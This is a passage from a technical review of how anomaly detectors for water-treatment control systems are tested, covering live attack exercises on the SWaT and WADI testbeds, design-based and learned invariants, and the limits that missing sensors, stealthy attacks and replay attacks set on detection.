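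The sample was also effectively smaller than 27 attacks, because five of them repeat another attack on the list, with the same targets and changes. Even if all 24 attacks in the last row had been independent, detecting 23 of them would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 80%.

All the detectors in the exercise read from a copy of the same historian, so its loss affected them all, including DAD, which is purely design-based. An experiment on recorded data would not reveal this weakness, because the data are always available. *AICrit* recommends placing detectors at several points in the plant, so that an attacker would have to disable several data sources at once. A simpler precaution would be an alarm that sounds whenever the data stop arriving. It could not distinguish an attack from a crashed server, but operators would know that their detector was no longer working.

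AICrit raised no false alarms during the exercise, but its developers had just retrained it because SUTD had recalibrated sensors, installed new equipment and replaced filter membranes. Ten five-hour slots would also provide only 50 hours of evidence. With 95% confidence, 50 hours without a false alarm rules out only rates above about one every 17 hours. Even twelve uninterrupted days without one would be compatible with a false alarm every four days, while the target is fewer than one in six months.

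Another result in *AICrit* shows that performance on recorded data can be a poor guide to performance on a live plant. A neural network trained on labelled attacks had a detection rate of 99.29% and a false-alarm rate of 0.002% on benchmark data. On the live SWaT plant, its detection rate was 1.3% and its false-alarm rate was 87.14%. *AICrit* attributes the difference to changing operation, ageing components and brief data errors. These could explain the false alarms, but the detection rate may have fallen partly because detectors trained on labelled attacks often miss new kinds, even in recorded data.

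### What happened in later exercises

For the 2022 exercise, SUTD combined AICrit's models with DAD's design-based rules. The combined detector caught 19 of 22 attacks by SUTD's own team and raised three false alarms, all while the plant was returning to normal after an attack. Four commercial products caught fewer of the same attacks. Their alerts identified suspicious network traffic but did not show which part of the water treatment process was affected.

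One attack resembled the earlier emergency-drain example. The team opened a tank's drain by hand, and no sensor reported the drain's position to the PLC. The detector still raised an alarm because it had learned how fast the level normally falls when the outlet pump is running, and the level was falling faster than that. It did not need an example of an open drain because its training data covered the pump's normal effect well.

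Safety rules limit such tests. In another attack, the team kept a pump running to empty a tank, but the operators stopped the attack before the level reached its low mark. The detector raised no alarm, but every value was still within the plant's design limits, so the organisers did not count the attack as a process anomaly. The test therefore could not show whether the detector would have reacted before the tank ran dry. In a tank-overflow attack, the operators intervened at 1,250 mm. They also left ten minutes between attacks so that the plant could recover, which a real attacker would not do.

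SUTD has continued the exercises. Its *CISS 2025* (2025) reports that the finals opened on 29 September 2025, after a first stage selected ten teams. On the page, SUTD congratulates the top three attacking teams. Rankings of attackers help show how well people can compromise a plant, but comparing detectors also requires a list of attacks with the time of each alarm, which the 2021 and 2022 exercises partly provided.

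Recordings from the exercises can be useful for years. SUTD's *Datasets* lists three days of process and network data from 2017 and four days from 2019. The attacks in these recordings come from the exercises, so they add some variety to those in the familiar SWaT recording.

### The same detectors on SWaT and WADI

SWaT and WADI have the same owner and both move water through tanks, pipes and pumps, so a detector that works on one might work on the other. In 2020, SUTD researchers tested this by attacking both plants and running the same three detection methods on each. They built a linear model of each plant from normal data, and each method used the model's residuals differently.

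The first method raised an alarm when a single residual was too large, and the second used CUSUM. The third identified each sensor by the characteristic noise in its residuals, which comes partly from the sensor and partly from the process. An attacker who replaces a reading with a plausible value may not reproduce that noise. The researchers tuned the first two methods to a false-positive rate of at most 5% per sensor.

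| Method | On SWaT | On WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Single-residual threshold | detected simple false readings quickly, missed stealthy attacks | worked reasonably well on two attacks, poorly on the others |
| CUSUM | detected simple false readings quickly, missed stealthy attacks | worked poorly on every attack |
| Noise fingerprint | detected every attack, but more slowly | flagged every sample of three attacks, worked poorly on the others |

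The noise fingerprint produced few or no false alarms for almost all of SWaT's sensors, but on WADI its false-positive rate was above 5% for most sensors. The researchers suggested that WADI's sensors were more sensitive to disturbances from their surroundings. Even 5% would be far too high for continuous use, because at one decision a second a single sensor would produce 4,320 false alarms a day.

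Raman and colleagues found that CUSUM was the fastest of their four methods on SWaT, but in this experiment it was the least useful of three on WADI. The two experiments used different models and attacks, so their results do not contradict each other. They do show that an engineer could not choose CUSUM for a new plant just because it had worked well on SWaT.

The physical plants also caused problems that a clean dataset would hide. Some sensors had unnoticed faults during operation that was assumed to be normal, which made it harder to build useful models. Background noise differed between runs. The models had learned only from a running plant and gave unexpected results when it was switched off. A developer who tested only on continuous operation would not discover this problem until a planned shutdown.

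### From recorded data to the target plant

No single test covers everything operators need to know, so they have to combine different kinds of evidence. Ahmed and colleagues propose building a detector from recorded data, then connecting it to the live plant and testing it on both normal and altered readings before anyone relies on it. They would repeat the tuning and testing after a plant upgrade. The table adds staged attacks on a testbed and silent running, in which the detector records alarms at the target plant but nobody acts on them.

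| Step | What it can confirm | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | the model fits past operation and detects the recorded attacks | live data problems, later drift and new attacks |
| Altered live data | the detector works with the live data supply and flags changes of a known size | the response of controllers and equipment |
| Staged attacks on a testbed | the detector recognises real physical effects, and how soon | the target plant's equipment, noise and operating habits |
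| Silent running at the target plant | the false-alarm rate and the reliability of the data supply | the detection of attacks |

An operator can test a detector with altered live data at the plant that needs protection. Only the detector receives the altered copy, and the controllers still receive the true readings, so the process is unaffected. Suppose a detector has run silently at a waterworks for three months. Engineers could add 50 mm to one level reading in the detector's copy of the data and measure how long it takes to raise an alarm. They could repeat this at night, during maintenance and with each combination of pumps.

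Such a test shows how large a discrepancy must be for the detector to react amid the plant's actual noise. But, as with an altered recording, no controller responds to the change, so a discrepancy could persist in the copy when it would soon disappear in a real attack. Engineers could stage the same attack on a testbed to see how a controller reacts, then use a similar pattern in the altered data. How realistic the altered data were would still depend on how closely the testbed's controller resembled the plant's.

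Silent running should include the events most likely to cause false alarms, such as a change of season, a filter replacement and a shutdown. Three quiet months in summer would reveal little about winter operation. As calculated earlier, it would take about 18 months without a false alarm to show that a detector raises fewer than one every six months. An operator may reasonably start using a detector sooner, but should then treat its false-alarm rate as uncertain.

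Official guidance also calls for testing to continue after deployment. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and its Australian counterpart, issued principles that ask operators to weigh whether AI suits the task, test models continuously and keep people in charge of oversight. CISA lists process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes among the risks to manage. For an anomaly detector, the second risk is small if the detector only sends a message to an operator. It grows if an alarm can automatically close a valve or shut down a pump, because a false alarm then disturbs the plant. A detector connected to automatic controls may therefore need stronger evidence than one that only advises operators.

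### Are physical testbeds necessary?

The best argument for physical testbeds is that people using them have repeatedly found problems they had not thought to simulate. Examples include the irregular sampling and changed incoming water described earlier, the disabled historian, and models that failed when the plant stopped. Developers could now add all of these to a simulator, but only because they first saw them on a real plant.

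However, silent running on an operating plant could reveal many of the same problems without any attacks. A testbed is most valuable for tests that would be unacceptable on an operating plant, such as changing a PLC's program or cutting off a filter. A developer does not need a testbed to reject a detector that raises hundreds of false alarms a day, because recorded normal data are enough. Altering those data can also expose a detector that misses large offsets.

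SWaT's small size is an obvious limitation. It produces only about 7,200 gallons of water a day. As an example of the large systems that detectors will have to protect, Raman and colleagues give a plant that produces 100 million gallons a day, nearly 14,000 times as much. A larger plant may have long pipes, dozens of similar pumps and several crews with different habits, so its delays and normal variation can be quite different from SWaT's. SWaT also does not always run continuously. During the 2019 exercise it operated for eight hours a day, whereas a city needs water day and night.

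The people who attack a testbed also differ from those who might attack a plant. As Blakely notes, SWaT, WADI and HAI are purpose-built, and most of the public evidence comes from attacks by their own operators. Outside teams in the exercises bring new ideas, but they too receive technical documents and a list of targets, which could make their attacks more effective than a stranger's. But they have only a few hours and must not destroy the equipment, while a real intruder could study a plant for months and wait for a moment when an attack would look like routine maintenance.

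Blakely's sodium-loop records avoid one of these limitations because they were not produced for a security study, but the attacks on them were artificial. On a testbed, the plant's responses are real, but the plant exists mainly for research. Results that agree across both kinds of test are more convincing than another success on the same testbed.

A detector's success on one testbed also transfers poorly to other systems because industrial control systems are rarely identical (Wolsing, 2026). Raman and colleagues recommend designing a detector for a specific application instead of seeking one that works everywhere. They argue that a detector's generality can be judged only after tests on several operating plants. Few operators would allow staged attacks for that purpose, so testbed results can help to rule out a poor detector before it reaches a plant but can't show that a detector will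 work at every plant.

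## Does knowledge of the plant's design remove these limits?

Knowledge of the plant's design removes some of these limits. It lets a detector judge situations that never occurred in the records, and it makes alarms easier to understand. But it cannot reveal what happens in a part of the plant that has no sensors, and it cannot separate an attack from normal operation if both produce the same readings. Operators can reduce those two limits only by changing what they measure, for example by adding a sensor.

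### The same mass balance from a drawing and from records

For a tank with vertical sides, and flows that stay roughly constant over a short time, the mass balance described earlier becomes

floor area × change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time

An engineer can take the tank's floor area from a drawing. In the earlier examples it is 1.5 square metres, so each cubic metre per hour of net inflow raises the level by 0.185 mm per second.

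Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, obtained an equation of the same form from records alone. Their detector, GeCo, learned this relation for the level L in SWaT's first tank:

L(t) = 1.0 × L(t−1) + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

If the readings are one second apart, with level in millimetres and flow in cubic metres an hour, the inflow coefficient implies a floor area of 1.45 square metres and the outflow coefficient 1.41. A tank has only one floor area, so noise or slightly inaccurate flow meters probably account for the difference. Wolsing and colleagues give a similar explanation for the constant, 0.009. In an idle tank, this constant would make the model predict a rise of 32 mm an hour. The error matters little in GeCo, which starts each prediction from the latest reading, but a model that ran for an hour without new readings would be wrong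 by 32 mm.

The fitted equation and the one from the drawing differ more when the records lack variety. Nijsse and colleagues fitted mass balances to SWaT's tanks and found that the outflow from the fourth-stage tank was nearly constant, so the inflow alone was enough to predict the change in level. If someone halves the outflow, the level rises faster than such a balance predicts, and a correct reading raises an alarm. The equation from the drawing would still hold because it includes the outflow even if the outflow never varied in the records. It could also include the emergency drain if the detector receives the drain's position.

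A design equation still needs records. If the inflow meter reads 2% too high at 2.5 cubic metres an hour, the predicted rise is 0.56 mm a minute too large, which adds up to 33 mm in an hour. Drawings do not show how large such errors are, so engineers have to set the tolerance from normal data. Nijsse and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the residuals in held-out normal records. The false-alarm rate of a design-based detector therefore depends on normal data, as it does for a data-only detector, and a meter that slowly loses its calibration can cause false alarms in both.

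### Rules that engineers write by hand

Besides mass balances, invariants can describe pump behavior, control logic and timing. Nijsse and colleagues also use the rule that a running pump passes roughly its usual flow and a stopped pump passes none, but they don't check it just after the pump has switched. *AICrit* describes a rule from SWaT's control logic, under which pump P101 starts only if the first tank is above its low mark and the third-stage tank is below its high mark. Ahmed and colleagues give the example that the ultrafiltration unit needs cleaning at least every 30 minutes to keep the pressure drop across it within safe limits.

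DAD, the design-based detector from the 2021 exercise, consists of such rules, which its developers took from the PLC code, operator manuals and design documents. According to *AICrit*, DAD had outperformed all other detectors in several earlier exercises, so researchers treat it as the standard for SWaT.

Adepu and Mathur report that hand-written invariants immediately detected 10 of the 18 attacks that outside teams launched against SWaT in one series. Six of the eight missed attacks caused no process anomaly while the researchers were watching. Excluding those six, the invariants detected 10 of 12, or 83%. Adepu and Mathur trace one miss to having no invariant for the chemical properties of the water. A data-only detector that monitors every channel does not require anyone to remember to include the chemistry, although it may still miss the attack.

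The same invariants ran inside the PLCs and at the historian. One attack stopped the historian from receiving data from the first PLC, which shows the benefit of running checks inside the PLC. But operators could not rely on the checks in a PLC that an attacker had reprogrammed.

The main drawback of this approach is the expert time it requires. Wolsing and colleagues mention that experts from Singapore's Public Utilities Board worked for months on a system model of SWaT without success, although SWaT is far smaller than a city's plant. They add that hand-made models are often incomplete. Some cover only the water flows, which leaves an attacker free to interfere with everything else.

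### Mixed approaches

Several detectors use some design knowledge and learn the rest, which takes less work than writing every rule.

| Detector | What engineers supply | What the detector learns from records |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | which signals belong to each stage | all relations between those signals |
| AICrit | which devices affect one another | the size and conditions of each effect |
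| Physics-informed network | equations for part of the process | whatever the equations leave out |
| GeCo | general types of formula | which signals and coefficients to use |

**Separate autoencoders.** Two papers give different accounts of which version did best in the autoencoder experiment described earlier. Raman and colleagues say it was the six separate autoencoders, one for each stage, whereas Ahmed and colleagues say it was the single one for the whole plant. Both papers explain the result by saying that each autoencoder captured the dependencies within its own stage and that spreading the models over the plant reduced the computing required. This explanation fits only the separate autoencoders. Ahmed and colleagues also use one abbreviation for two of the three versions, so they probably confused the labels.

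Modeling each stage separately takes little engineering work, since any plant drawing shows which sensors belong to which stage. But a model of one stage cannot check whether the water leaving that stage reaches the next.

**AICrit** also covers relations between stages. For the first tank, one network predicts the next level from the current level, inflow and outflow, while another uses only past levels. Decision trees learn when each valve opens and closes. Alarms can therefore be specific. One in 2021, for example, indicated that a valve was closed while a pump was running.

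Raman and colleagues found AICrit more accurate than the separate autoencoders. In the 2021 exercise, DAD, which learns from data, had the same overall detection rate as AICrit, which uses a carefully hand-built set of invariants. This comparison covers only the plant for which both detectors were developed.

AICrit's developers still had to retrain it after maintenance. One pressure sensor's highest reading was 20.00 in one recording and 0.06 in another, a change that *AICrit* links to new filter membranes. The drawings did not change, because they show which devices the sensor depends on but not how a worn membrane behaves.

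**Physics-informed networks.** These include the equations in the training itself. A typical network minimises

(prediction error)² + λ × (violation of the mass balance)²

where λ sets how much the second term counts. That term needs no recorded outcome, so developers can calculate it for invented situations, such as an open drain with the inlet closed. The network can then learn a sensible response to something that never happened. A very large λ would make it follow the equation even where the real tank leaks, and the equation gives no information about quantities it does not contain, such as the pH.

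*AICrit* cites a physics-informed graph network that beat ten other methods on recorded data from SWaT and WADI, but cautions that such results may not carry over to a live plant. *AICrit* also calls its own level model a physics-based neural network, but the model's training minimises only prediction error, so the physics determines only its inputs. The model has no better basis than any other learned model for predicting the effect of an unused drain.

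GeCo does not require an engineer to describe the plant. For each sensor and actuator, it tries formulas that add or multiply a small number of other signals, fits the coefficients and keeps the formula with the smallest error. It then accumulates the differences between predictions and readings, much as CUSUM does. Experts can add new types of formula for particular physical effects, and different plants could share them.

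Wolsing and colleagues tested GeCo on four datasets, where it did better than five other detectors on most measures and about as well as rules derived by experts. Shi and colleagues found GeCo's residuals unusually stable on SWaT, but on WADI the residuals separated attacks from normal operation much less well.

GeCo's equations are readable, so an engineer can use the plant's drawings to correct them with little effort. If a tank's equation contains the inflow but not the outflow, the engineer can add the missing term. The engineer can also remove a signal that has no physical connection to the tank. The balances that Nijsse and colleagues fitted contained small terms for flows in other stages, and removing them reduced the share of variation explained by at most 0.005. Few people could make such corrections to a neural network with thousands of weights.

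Language models may reduce the work further. In *InvarLLM* (2024), a language model proposes invariants and a statistical test discards those that do not fit the plant's logs. The remaining invariants raised no false alarms on SWaT and WADI, which gives a precision of 100%. Precision does not measure how many attacks a detector misses, since a detector that raised only one alarm, a correct one, would also score 100%. The attacks in those two recordings span about six days, and a detector that averages one false alarm every two days could go that long without one. The test also cannot judge proposals about conditions that are absent from the logs. A language model might correctly propose how an emergency drain affects the level, but logs in which the drain stays closed can neither confirm nor refute it.

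### Why missing meters set a ceiling

An invariant can expose an attack only if the plant measures the quantities it relates, as it did in two attacks on SWaT. In one, the attackers switched off a pump, but the standby pump started and water kept flowing, which broke the rule linking the first pump to the flow. In the other, they lowered a level reading by 1 mm a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling, which broke the mass balance.

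Many attacks break none of these rules, so the mined invariants in Cho's audit flagged only 13 to 16 of SWaT's 36 attacks.

Nijsse and colleagues tested two sets of invariants. The larger set did better, but it benefited from knowledge of the attacks. Their first five invariants missed SWaT's ten-hour attack completely. They then accepted relations that fitted the normal data less closely, which gave them nine invariants. The attack violated one of these, a balance for the fourth-stage tank, in 89% of its samples.

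| | Five invariants | Nine invariants |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | 12 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Share of attack samples in the covered attacks | 10% | 82% |
| Normal samples that break a rule | 0.21% | 0.36% |

An attack counts as covered if it breaks a rule in more than 1% of its samples, so the table does not show how soon an operator would learn of the attack. With a reading every five seconds, the last row works out to about 36 violations a day with five invariants and 62 with nine. Nijsse and colleagues designed the rules to check batches of training data, where an occasional violation does not matter. An operator using them for live alarms would have to combine successive violations or widen the tolerances.

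On WADI, no such adjustment would be enough. Nijsse and colleagues found seven rules linking actuators to flows, which covered 3 of 14 attacks, but they found no reliable mass balance because the plant does not meter what its consumers use. Suppose the inlet of the 1.5-square-metre tank is closed, its outflow has no meter, and its level reading falls by 20 mm in a minute. That reading is consistent with a demand of 1.8 cubic metres an hour, but a false reading that fell by 30 mm would be consistent with a demand of 2.7 cubic metres an hour. Knowing the exact floor area doesn't help, because the only equation is used to calculate the unknown flow and can't also check the level reading.

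The drawing still rules out some readings. With the inlet closed, the level cannot rise, and it cannot fall faster than the outlet pipe allows. Checking for these limits would catch a crude attack, but a wide range of false readings would stay within them and look like ordinary demand.

The limit also depends on the process. HAI's boiler and turbine have almost no actuator switching and no tanks that obey a simple mass balance, so the same search found only three weak relations there. Engineers might write an energy balance instead, but it would need measurements of heat as well as flow. On SWaT, Nijsse and colleagues left out the chemical sensors, whose readings had drifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal and attack recordings. Their rules therefore do not cover water quality, a gap Adepu and Mathur also found in their own hand-written rules.

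Operators can find such gaps before they buy a detector by listing every tank, pump and pipe and marking those that appear in a relation whose quantities the plant measures. An attack on an unmarked component could go unnoticed by these rules.

### Attacks that no passive detector can catch

A passive detector only observes the commands and readings and does not influence the plant. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2013), Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo showed exactly what lies beyond the reach of any such detector on a linear plant. The plant without an attack follows

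x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)
y(k) = C x(k)

where x(k) is the plant's internal state at step k, u(k) the commands and y(k) the readings. The matrix A describes how the state develops by itself, B how commands change it and C which parts of it the sensors measure. An attack can change the state, the readings or both.

An attack is undetectable if the plant could have produced the same readings without it, under the same commands and from some possible starting state. A detector computes its alarm from the commands u and the readings y. If both are identical with and without the attack, the detector must give the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm in normal operation. This holds whether the detector uses a neural network or a perfect physical model with exact values for A, B and C.

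For example, suppose a pump moves water from one tank to another, and only the first has a level sensor:

L₁(k+1) = L₁(k) + 27.8 u₁(k) − 20 u₂(k)
L₂(k+1) = L₂(k) + 20 u₂(k) − a(k)
y(k) = L₁(k)

Here u₁ is the state of the inlet valve, u₂ is the state of the pump, and a(k) is the water that an attacker drains from the second tank, expressed as a fall in level. Because a(k) does not appear in the equation for L₁, it has no effect on the readings. The second tank could run dry undetected even if the detector had a perfect model of both tanks. This is the simplest case of the ceiling from WADI, and the attacker does not have to falsify anything.

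Design knowledge also lets engineers calculate from a linear plant's matrices whether undetectable attacks exist through a given set of devices. In the example, a level sensor on the second tank would make a(k) visible, and engineers could establish this by calculation before installing the sensor.

Replay is the simplest attack that falsifies readings. The replayed readings satisfy every mass balance because the historian recorded them while the plant was actually running. If the current commands differ from the recorded ones, the mismatch can reveal the attack, for instance when the inlet is open but the level appears to fall. Commands hardly change in steady operation, which helps explain why none of Blakely's detector families caught replay on either process.

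Nijsse and colleagues ran a related test on invariants. They cut normal records into 12 pieces, reordered them and checked every sample. The rearranged records broke a rule in only 0.12% to 0.36% of samples, all at the joins. Nijsse and colleagues conclude that such data require cryptographic proof of where readings come from, because physical rules cannot provide it.

Raman and colleagues note that concealment has also defeated data-only detectors in published experiments.

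### The harm possible below a threshold

Few attacks on a real plant match normal operation exactly, but sensor noise forces every detector to tolerate some discrepancy, and an attack that stays within that tolerance raises no alarm. A detection rate measured on a fixed list of attacks does not capture this risk, because an attacker who knows the detector can choose an attack that is not on the list.

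Urbina and colleagues therefore proposed a different measure in their 2016 paper on stealthy attacks. They assume that the attacker knows the detector and stays undetected, and calculate the largest deviation per unit of time that such an attack can cause. They plot this against the expected time between false alarms. Of two detectors with the same false-alarm rate, the better one allows less deviation.

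Suppose the two tests from the tank example each give one false alarm a month. The stateless test allows a residual of up to 10 mm every minute. The CUSUM test, with an allowance of 3 mm and a threshold of 20 mm, lets the residuals total up to 20 mm plus 3 mm for each minute. Suppose also that the controller acts on the false reading, so the true level ends up wrong by the same amount, and that the tank overflows after a rise of 400 mm.

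| | Stateless test | CUSUM test |
|---|---|---|
| Largest hidden error after one hour | 600 mm | 200 mm |
| Shortest time to an undetected overflow | 40 minutes | about 2 hours |

Both tests would immediately catch a sudden false jump of 50 mm, so trying them only on crude attacks would show no difference between them. The table shows that CUSUM would give the staff three times as long before the tank overflows. If someone reads a gauge on the tank every hour, an overflow might happen between two readings with the stateless test, but would not with CUSUM.

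A more accurate model can reduce the possible harm. If a better flow meter let the engineer halve both CUSUM settings without causing more false alarms, the largest hidden error after an hour would drop from 200 to 100 mm. Some hidden error would still be possible as long as the readings contained noise. Urbina and colleagues found that a suitable combination of model, test and settings could limit the effect of stealthy attacks in several cases.

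The calculation is easy for one tank and one residual. For a neural network that monitors fifty signals, finding the worst undetected attack is a hard search problem, and failing to find a worse attack does not prove that none exists. The measure also assumes a very capable attacker, so most real intruders would probably do less harm than it indicates. It gives the size of a deviation but not its consequences, since 200 mm may be harmless in a half-empty tank and serious in a full one.

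### Adding sensors and test signals

An extra sensor can make an undetectable attack detectable, but only if the attacker cannot falsify its readings together with the others. A second level sensor connected to the same PLC adds little protection against someone who controls that PLC. The extra sensor needs its own wiring to the detector, and preferably a different measuring principle, so that a single fault or manipulation does not affect both sensors.

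Sometimes a very simple device is enough. Wolsing and colleagues cite an attack on a Texas water facility in which tanks overflowed for up to 45 minutes before anyone detected it. A float switch near the rim, wired directly to an alarm, would respond to the water itself, regardless of the level reading. The operator would need other instruments to detect a tank running dry or a wrong chemical dose.

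Technicians must also install, calibrate and repair each sensor, and they can reach some locations only during a shutdown. When two sensors disagree, identifying the wrong one requires a third sensor or a relation such as the mass balance. Each additional comparison can also cause false alarms. On WADI, metering all consumers would make a mass balance possible, but a city would need an enormous number of accurately synchronised meters to do the same.

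Instead of adding sensors, operators can add a small test signal to the commands. Mo and Sinopoli proposed this defence in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). The controller adds a random variation to each command and sends that variation to the detector. Live readings contain the plant's response to the current variation, but recorded readings contain its response to an earlier one. The detector raises an alarm if the current response is missing. It is no longer passive, so the limit for passive detectors does not apply. Raman and colleagues recommend methods based on the same challenge-and-response principle.

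Suppose the invented tank has an adjustable inlet valve, and the controller randomly raises or lowers the inflow by 2% each minute. The level then changes by 0.56 mm a minute more or less than usual. If noise in each minute's change has a standard deviation of 2 mm, a single minute reveals nothing. Averaged over n minutes, the noise shrinks to 2/√n, and the response is three standard deviations in size when

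n = (3 × 2 / 0.56)² ≈ 115 minutes

Varying the inflow by 4% would reduce this to about 29 minutes. But in the linear control problem that Mo and Sinopoli analysed, the added control cost, which includes larger swings in the process and more actuator effort, grows with the square of the signal's size. Doubling the signal therefore makes detection about four times as fast but also quadruples the added control cost. On a real plant, constant small adjustments could also wear out a valve sooner, and operators of a process with narrow quality limits may not accept any deliberate disturbance.

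Many devices in a water plant are either on or off, so a 2% change is impossible. An operator could vary the timing instead, for example by starting a pump at a randomly chosen level between 500 and 520 mm. But this would test the readings only when the pump starts, and engineers would have to check every such variation against the plant's safety limits.

The method protects only the parts of the plant where the signal has a measurable effect. If the second tank in the earlier example has no sensor, varying the pump's operation will not reveal that someone is draining the tank. The signal must also stay secret, because an attacker who knows it and has a good model of the plant could calculate the expected response. The generator and the detector should therefore run on equipment that stays secure even if the PLC is compromised, which adds to the cost for an older plant whose controllers were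 not designed for this method.
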